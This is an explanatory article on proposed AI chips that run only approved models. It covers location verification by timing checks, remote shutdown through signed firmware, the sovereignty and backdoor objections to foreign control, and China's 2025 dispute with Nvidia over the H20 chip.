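# Sovereignty and backdoor objections to foreign-controlled AI chips that restrict which models run

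## What are chips that restrict which models run?

A chip that restricts which models run is a proposed type of AI hardware that would run only AI models that an outside body had approved. That body might be a foreign government, a foreign company or an international authority. The chip itself would check for approval, so its owner could not skip this step. Researchers have proposed such chips mainly to enforce international agreements on dangerous AI. Critics object that a country buying them would be installing a backdoor in its own data centres, or giving up decisions that belong to its own government.

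Much of this argument relies on evidence about weaker controls, such as software that reports a chip's location. Reporting information, letting someone abroad switch the chip off, and letting someone abroad choose what it runs are separate capabilities.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

An accelerator, or AI chip, does the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the usual example. A model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference means running the finished model to get answers. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip.

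Control over firmware rests on digital signatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how they work. A party creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the signing key, and uses it to mark files as genuine. The other is public and lets any person or device confirm who made the mark. Secure boot applies the same check when a device powers on. The device starts only with software signed by an authority it trusts, normally the manufacturer, so an owner can physically possess a chip and still be unable to change what it does at startup.

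A hash is a short code that a known method computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, in practice no two files share a hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

Remote attestation combines these tools to let a chip prove cryptographically to a distant party what it is and what software it is running. Nvidia uses it in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. A small program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which are signed using a certificate stored on the GPU. Nvidia's service then compares them with the values expected from a genuine, unaltered chip and returns a pass or a fail. The result covers the chip and its configuration, but doesn't tell Nvidia which model the customer is running. Because Nvidia is a US company, buyers outside the US already have a foreign company deciding whether their chips pass.

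### How a model allowlist would work

A model allowlist is a list of approved model weights, and a chip that enforces it runs only those. A blocklist would instead stop named models and allow all others. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that the state of testing favours an allowlist because evaluators cannot reliably rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so an unexamined model cannot count as safe. Under an allowlist, the buyer state, meaning the state where the chips are located, cannot run a model on them until the approving body approves it.

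The process starts when that body decides whether to approve a model. Scher lists several ways a model might qualify. Developers could filter its training data, remove particular skills after training or train it to refuse certain requests, and testers could try to confirm that it cannot do the prohibited work. None of these methods is robust yet, so approval would involve a good deal of judgement. A foreign body would set the criteria and decide the doubtful cases.

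Next, the body computes a hash of the approved weights so that a chip can identify them. The hash must match exactly, so if a hospital adapts an approved model to the local language, which changes the weights, the chip will no longer identify it as approved. Someone, possibly also abroad, has to decide whether adapted versions need fresh approval. A large model's weights are spread over many chips, so the approval would have to cover the pieces.

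The body then signs the approval. The public key stored in the chip determines whose signature the chip accepts. A national regulator could approve a model for domestic use, but the chip would not run it until the holder of the signing key also agreed. There can be more than one key holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically.

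When the owner loads a model, the firmware computes its hash, looks for a valid signed approval, and runs the model or refuses it. Whoever writes the firmware can change this check with an update. The check is also technically hard to enforce, because an accelerator does arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives, and a user might disguise a model as some other calculation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, single out identifying disguised weights as a difficulty. Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this called an "allow list operation stack". The authority would certify particular jobs, such as inference with one named model on one type of server, and issue the code for each, and the chip would run only that code. This would make disguise much harder, but it would also extend the authority's control from models to every program on the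 chip.

If an approved model later proves dangerous, the body can issue a new list without it or let the approval expire. Scher and Thiergart expect restrictions of this kind to be especially hard to defend against a determined owner unless they depend on licences that expire. Shorter approvals are therefore more secure, but they also require the buyer to return more often to the controlling party (the state, company or body that decides what the chip may do). The controlling party could then stop a model by declining to renew its approval, without having to break into anything.

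### Four degrees of control

A model allowlist is the most restrictive kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports on the chip's use or enforces rules about it. These mechanisms can be divided into four levels of restriction.

| Degree | What happens | What the controlling party gains |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip, or software beside it, gives evidence of where it is | Knowledge of the chip's whereabouts |
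| Use reporting | The chip, or software beside it, gives evidence of what it is doing | Knowledge of the owner's activity |
| Operating licence | The chip will not start, or runs at reduced capacity, without a current permission | Power to stop the chip |
| Model allowlist | The chip runs only approved weights | Power to choose among the owner's uses |

Tools that report a chip's location already exist. Location verification covers any check on where an exported chip is, whether by inspection, certification or timed signals. For timed signals, servers in known places send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring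 software, Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented it as opt-in. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is also mainly about location.

Some reporting on how chips are used already exists. Nvidia's agent collects figures on utilisation, power, temperature and errors, but it is read-only and cannot change how the server runs. These figures show how hard a chip is working and give only hints about what it is running. Researchers are trying to infer more from them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but found no systematic test of them against operators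 who disguise their workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the electric current a GPU draws. Its classifier distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on model families that were not in its training data. That result is useful for a treaty that bans training, but the method cannot yet identify which model is running.

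*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an operating licence system, in which firmware disables a chip unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they could verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely, and found public documentation suggesting that Nvidia's H100 can do all three. An owner with physical access could still attack the hardware, though perhaps not reliably across thousands of chips. The estimate is not evidence that any manufacturer has added such a system, and Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches. A licence that expires comes very close to being a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working.

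The evidence on model allowlists comes from research proposals. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of chips limited to approved functions as medium and put them two to five years away. Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locked" chips that block forbidden work, and see major technical obstacles to making them tamper-proof. Ansari ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise finds that full governance inside the chip is not yet available for most hardware. Scher looks for precedents throughout but offers no law or existing AI chip as a precedent for the allowlist. The nearest case is digital rights management, the cryptographic locks on films and software, which has a poor record of stopping unapproved use.

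Drafts of international agreements similarly include registries of chip locations more often than controls built into the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry, four include kill switches and three include licensing through firmware. The comparison has no separate row for chips that run only approved models. The closest entry is official approval before a training run, which four proposals include.

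The degrees can overlap in practice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Both arrangements are called location verification, and both give somebody the power to stop the chip. The most important detail of any location scheme is therefore what happens to a chip when its location report doesn't arrive.

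### Why anyone proposes them

The argument for location reporting is that it would help counter smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under those controls. Barnett points to a US prosecution in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia says smuggling is the reason for its new requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an earlier step, taken amid smuggling to China, that required cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

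An allowlist addresses a different worry, about models that already exist. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few in a single cluster. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. If a dangerous model began to circulate, limits on training would come too late. Governments would have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models.

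Barnett would much rather prevent the training of such models than rely on this fallback. It would require controlling even small clusters, which may prove prohibitively difficult. Scher and Thiergart add that if a model can run on consumer hardware, putting all that hardware under one authority is probably infeasible. So an allowlist would help most with dangerous models that are too demanding to run on chips it doesn't cover. It is uncertain how many such models there will be, and for how long, so the benefit a buyer state could expect in return for its loss of control is equally uncertain.

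### The backdoor objection and the sovereignty objection

A backdoor, strictly speaking, is a means of access or control that is hidden from the owner. Critics also use the word for disclosed controls, and whether it fits those is part of the dispute. The backdoor objection is that a control can be used for something other than its stated purpose. The controlling party might abuse it, for instance by using a compliance channel to spy. An outsider might steal the signing key or find a flaw in the firmware. Proponents take this objection seriously. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or widen state surveillance, and Scher lists political repression among the possible misuses of verification. Chinese regulators raised this kind of objection when they summoned Nvidia in 2025 over its H20 chip.

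The sovereignty objection applies even if the allowlist works exactly as its makers disclosed, the key is safe, and the approving body is honest. Suppose a ministry in the buyer state wants to run a model trained by the country's own universities, but the foreign body has not approved it or wants six more months of tests. The chips stay idle or run something else, and people whom the country's citizens cannot vote out have made a decision about its hospitals or its army.

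Published code, outside audits and better protection of keys can weaken the backdoor objection, because they make hidden functions and break-ins less likely. They don't address the sovereignty objection, because the foreign party would still have power over the chip even if an audit found no flaws. To answer that objection, a proposal has to change who holds the power, how far it extends, or what the buyer gets in exchange. The backdoor objection applies even to a chip that only reports its location, since the report can leak or give an attacker a way in. The sovereignty objection is modest for such a chip, but grows sharply once someone abroad can stop the chip or choose which models it runs. Technical studies often leave out the sovereignty objection. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude sovereignty from their assessment, and when they call a regime of monitored and controllable chips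 sufficient, they mean that it would work on states that had already accepted it.

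## What did China accuse Nvidia of in 2025, and what followed?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was worried about tracking and remote shutdown. It did not allege that anyone abroad could choose which models the chip ran, so the episode is evidence of how a buyer state reacts to controls weaker than an allowlist of models. China then discouraged purchases of the H20 and later limited imports of a more powerful Nvidia chip. Observers disagree about why it did so.

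### A chip made to fit the export rules

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, a slimmed-down version of its H100, to comply. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

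In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 exports to China by requiring a licence for them. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as an important bargaining chip in the US-China tariff dispute. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its accounts.

The administration reversed the ban in July. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the reversal while visiting Beijing, and that the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

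US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by describing the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced. They also said that selling it could help curb the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after these remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), and China's commerce ministry denied that the country had asked for the ban to end.

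In May, members of the US Congress proposed location checks on chips in the Chip Security Act. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors that manufacturers could use to control them remotely. It suggested that people whose jobs involve secrets use Chinese chips and operating systems. Days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

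### The summons and its evidence

In its short notice, the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips. As grounds, it said that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking and location functions before export, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. The official English account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), gives the same grounds.

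The summons was a mild legal step. According to Geopolitechs, each of the three laws has an article that lets officials summon a company once they have discovered a significant risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and the fine for a company that refuses to fix a security flaw in its products is at most 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC did not announce for Nvidia, would have been far more serious. The CAC opened a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms became wary of the company.

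Neither of the CAC's grounds is evidence about the H20 itself. A bill about future exports cannot show what Nvidia built into a chip launched in 2023. The experts' reported remark is ambiguous, because a technology can be mature without being installed in a particular product. The CAC did not name the experts. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the German technology site Heise asked which experts the CAC meant and said it knew of no confirmation that such technologies existed.

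The CAC's claims about tracking and remote shutdown may have come from a Reuters report of May 2025. In it, Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, said the technology for tracking chips was readily available and Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the report described this as more complex to implement than location checks. If the CAC was relying on these experts, its claim about tracking had much better support than its claim about remote shutdown.

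The CAC published no test results with the notice, identified no specific flaw and did not explain how a backdoor would work. It does not appear to have published any technical findings since. News reports from November 2026 attribute China's continuing limits on Nvidia chips to concern about dependence on US technology, and do not mention anyone finding a backdoor. The accusation against the H20 is therefore unsubstantiated, though nobody has disproved it, since it is hard to show that a complex chip has no hidden function.

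Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, among other reports). The statement leaves out location tracking and accidental vulnerabilities, both of which the CAC had raised. A chip that only reported its location might not count as one that someone could "access or control", and an accidental vulnerability is not a backdoor.

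### From criticism to discouraged purchases

Chinese state media demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia in a 1 August commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025). The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the commentary never ran in the printed *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, although many outlets reported it as the paper's verdict. An editor named Meng Fanzhe posted it on the paper's WeChat commentary account, with a chatty sign-off and a video version. The post put pressure on Nvidia while committing the top leadership to much less than a commentary in the printed paper, which could have been taken as the leadership's view.

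On 10 August, another account, Yuyuan Tantian, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. This went further than the CAC, which had only asked Nvidia to explain the risk. The same article also made complaints unrelated to backdoors. It described the H20 as neither environmentally friendly nor advanced, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

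Experts who spoke to the state-run *China Daily* were more careful. In *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an industry ministry expert committee, said that Nvidia would be digging its own grave if its chips really had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, predicted that the concern would speed up the adoption of Chinese chips whether or not anyone confirmed it.

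The government was also pressing buyers privately. Over several weeks, authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies. Because it was advice and not a published ban, firms had no formal decision to challenge, and the government could soften it without announcing a change.

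H20 sales never recovered. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under the new US licences. VectorShift reports in its summary of the company's November earnings call that large orders did not arrive because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. US approval was also an obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had warned investors in August that it might be unable to make a competitive data-centre chip for China that the US government would approve.

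### The H200 and Nvidia's position in late 2026

The United States had barred exports to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. President Trump said in 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The arrangement also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

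The Chinese government then became the main constraint. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told several companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The government wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

Two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and smaller quantities had entered through intermediaries. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions an October university procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

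Chinese firms still wanted the chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

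Nvidia's licensed sales to China grew during 2026, from a very low base. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1% of the $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter reported in August, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China, about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast. That share is far below the 13% of two years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the older figure covers all of Nvidia's products.

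These figures show how much China matters to Nvidia's business, but not Nvidia's share of the AI chips that Chinese firms buy. That share is harder to measure when some chips arrive through unofficial channels.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Caixin describes the new management as much more cautious about China than Huang was. The halt may therefore have been Nvidia's own decision, and counting it as another Chinese restriction would be a mistake.

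### Security, bargaining or protection?

One possible explanation is that Chinese officials were worried about security, and several facts fit it. The state security ministry published its warning ten days before the summons, and the US government had openly proposed putting location checks on chips. The guidance against the H20 was strictest for government and national security work, where a shutdown or leak would do the most harm. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), written for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, cites sources close to the CAC who said the agency feared the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely. That fear was about future US policy and didn't depend on the H20 having a backdoor.

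The government's later conduct is harder to reconcile with a belief that Nvidia's chips already contained a working backdoor. Beijing let some of China's largest internet companies install thousands of H200s, which come from the same manufacturer and chip generation as the H20, on sale in China since 2023. A government might accept that risk in limited numbers and outside sensitive work. But it would then be managing a possible danger, and the CAC had described the problem in its notice as already discovered.

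Bargaining explains the timing well. The CAC acted days after US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm and about two weeks after Washington lifted the H20 ban. Washington had itself made chip exports part of the trade dispute. A summons was also convenient because officials could drop the matter without reversing a formal ruling. Chen argues that the CAC was sending a political signal, partly to a domestic audience, and showing that China could reject a deal on poor terms.

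Bargaining may explain why the CAC acted that week, but it does much less to explain why import limits were still in force more than a year later. Chen expected H20 sales to remain strong, which would have made sense if the summons had been mainly a signal, but sales collapsed. When the United States later offered the better H200, Beijing still kept most of the chips out. It may have been holding out for something else, such as newer chips or concessions outside technology, but there is no public record of a demand that would have ended the restrictions.

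The main evidence that Beijing was protecting domestic chipmakers is which purchases it restricted. It was prepared to let firms buy H200s for training, where Chinese chips could not yet match them, but pushed firms towards Chinese processors for inference. A government that wanted to build up its own industry would set roughly those limits. It would also have had reason to distrust the H20 after US officials described selling the chip as a way to hold back Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the Trump administration wanted to keep China dependent on US technology, which conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

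Investors also expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. On 28 August 2025, the day after Nvidia reported its results, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose 10.4% and those in Cambricon, which designs AI chips, rose 15.7%, according to Fortune. These gains are weak evidence of China's motive, because a policy adopted purely for security could have helped the same companies.

Protection also hurt Chinese AI companies. They were short of computing power, and the tripling of server prices made the shortage worse, which may be why officials allowed some H200s in. Protection alone also does not explain why the CAC acted in July 2025, when the H20 had already been on sale for well over a year.

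The three explanations don't exclude one another. Security and protection are especially hard to separate, because buying Chinese chips both defends against foreign shutdown and subsidises Chinese industry. The split between training and inference, for example, favours domestic suppliers where they are most competitive. It also makes sense for security, because switching off inference chips would interrupt services in use at the time, while switching off training chips would mostly delay future models.

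Concern about dependence on the United States best connects the events of this episode. Chinese officials had no published evidence that anyone could switch off an H20, but they had seen Washington cut off the supply in April 2025 with an export rule, which required no special function in the chip. The CAC stated its complaint as a backdoor objection, but much of what China did afterwards is easier to understand as a response to dependence, which is closer to the sovereignty objection.

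It is less clear how much of that response was meant to protect the country and how much to help its chipmakers. If Washington abandoned its tracking proposals and Beijing then relaxed its limits, that would support the security explanation. If Beijing kept its limits on inference chips but lifted limits wherever Chinese products still lagged, helping chipmakers would look like the stronger motive.

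## Can today's AI chips be tracked, shut down or restricted from abroad?

Nvidia can already estimate which country a data-centre chip is in if the owner installs Nvidia's software. There is no public evidence that Nvidia or the US government can remotely switch off a chip already in use, although Nvidia controls the firmware and could add that ability in an update. Nobody can yet make an ordinary AI chip run only approved models.

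### Location: what a timing check can prove

A timing check uses a server, called a landmark, whose location is known. The server sends the chip a random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows that the reply came from one particular chip, or at least from someone who holds that chip's key.

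Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal had time to cover 400 km in total, or 200 km each way, so the chip is at most 200 km from the server. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the possible distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A microwave link carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow for 300 km in the same example.

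The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. For example, if a chip is 30 km from the server but connected by 60 km of cable, the signal spends 0.6 milliseconds travelling there and back. If the network equipment and the signing add another 0.9 milliseconds, the server measures 1.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 150 km.

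Location checks time a chip's reply to a server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the chip look closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher who works on these checks, gives the example of a chip sold for use in Malaysia. A fast reply to a nearby server lets officials rule out that the chip is far away. A slow reply proves much less, since smuggling or a congested network could cause it.

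With several landmarks, a regulator can estimate the chip's position as well as its maximum distance from each landmark. The position estimate is easier to manipulate than the maximum distance because it depends on the network's normal speed, and someone can shift it by delaying some replies more than others. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that smugglers could put chips where the estimates are ambiguous.

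The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Supporters of tracking cite less precise figures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund about 50. CSET's figure is compatible with these because it describes the best case rather than a typical one.

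Any of these figures is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is well over 1,500 km away, but none would reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip, so a location check would not detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet.

CSET compared timing checks with other ways of finding a chip, including satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning failed the security criterion. Timing checks were also more cost-effective than inspections, which never detected more diverted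 chips per dollar in more than 10 million simulated scenarios.

A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to CSET figures cited by the R Street Institute. On the chips themselves, Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, a former Intel firmware engineer says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* CSET also favours signing replies in firmware. Signing in ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, while new signing hardware would be the most secure but would not cover chips already sold. Some export-controlled chips lack the protected area that CSET's design uses to store keys and sign replies.

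This works only if those keys stay secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

### How Fleet Intelligence combines its evidence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, uses a timing check, telemetry and remote attestation. The telemetry consists of routine measurements of the GPUs, the server and the network, collected by a program on the customer's server. Remote attestation, repeated daily or on demand, checks that each GPU is genuine and unaltered. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the timing software measures delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers and infers a location about as precisely as other internet-based services do. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires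 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from these delays, the telemetry and other technical measurements.

Timing, attestation and telemetry each cover a weakness in the others. Timing alone would locate the device that responds, which might not be the chip in question. Attestation would confirm that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Telemetry could reveal that a group of GPUs had disappeared from the inventory or moved to a different server.

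NVIDIA supports the service on three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service therefore does not support attestation on the H20 and H200, the Hopper chips at the centre of the dispute with China. Hopper hardware may still be capable of it, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of attested timing checks on the H100, another Hopper chip.

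Fleet Intelligence also needs a cooperative owner, because the customer installs the program and a smuggler would leave it out. The service can therefore confirm that chips are where they should be, but a missing chip can be detected only from a gap in the records of a customer who was supposed to report it. That is probably why Nvidia moved from offering the tool to requiring foreign neoclouds to use it.

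### Foster's claims about what the chips can already do

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster and independent experts said that much of the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips was already built into them. Nvidia's public position at the time was that it could not track its products after sale. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected such tracking to show only which country a chip was in. He considered that far more information than the US export-control agency had at the time.

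In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could meet the location requirements of the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) covers the same interview, so Foster is still the only source for the claim. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

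The main point does not depend on Foster's account alone, because Nvidia's own conduct supports it. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia acknowledged it could feasibly develop a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying where chips are. It is still unclear how well any such system would work against a determined smuggler, and Nvidia's reported remark did not address that.

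None of this shows whether the chips can be shut down remotely. Foster also wants remote shutdown, and plans a bill that would require a valid licence to operate an advanced GPU. But in 2025 he was still asking how manufacturers would block unlicensed chips, which suggests he did not think the chips already had such a block.

### Shutdown: the power that comes with signed updates

Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches, and in August 2025 it added that they should not have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program is read-only and shows no sign of a kill switch. But it is unclear whether Nvidia could remotely disable hardware in a prohibited region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

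A vendor keeps some power over a chip after selling it, even without a hidden switch. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could write a new version that would not start without a licence and that owners could not replace with their own. Such a version would be harder to avoid because new AI software often needs a recent driver (the program through which a server's operating system controls the GPU), and the driver package can include new firmware. If the chip also blocks a return to older firmware, an owner who installs the update cannot undo it.

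But someone has to install the update first. In a data centre this is normally the operator, who can test a new version on a few machines or keep the old one. An operator that keeps the old version misses more security fixes over time and eventually cannot run new software. A vendor can therefore put gradual pressure on a customer by withholding updates, but the chips keep working in the meantime.

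Disconnecting a data centre from the internet limits the vendor further, because no command from outside can reach the chips and staff check updates before bringing them in by hand. This suits a military laboratory much better than a neocloud, whose customers need to reach its chips over the internet. It would also prevent timing checks from outside, so an owner who had promised to report the chips' location would need another way to prove it, such as inspections.

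Disconnecting a chip from outside networks does not help if the chip stops by itself when its permission runs out. Nvidia already uses a commercial version of this restriction in its optional virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines. The software obtains a licence from a server and loses performance if it cannot get one. Customers can run the licence server themselves on a closed network. The product shows that Nvidia can make data-centre software depend on a licence, but not that it can stop a chip whose owner uses other software.

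Researchers have proposed building a similar check into the chip's circuits. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls some essential circuitry and keeps a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Once the allowance ran out, the chip would stop working, even in an isolated data centre, until the owner obtained a new signed licence.

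No working prototypes of this kind of on-chip metering exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would then take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use.

### Workload: the limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted what buyers could do with its chips at least once. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released a gaming card that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers and sold separate products to miners. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, under the name Lite Hash Rate. Cards already sold kept their full speed. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, so that a user could not remove the limit by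 altering just one of them.

Miners had completely defeated the limit by May 2022, about 15 months after the first card went on sale. They had a strong financial motive and physical possession of the cards, as a state trying to escape an allowlist would.

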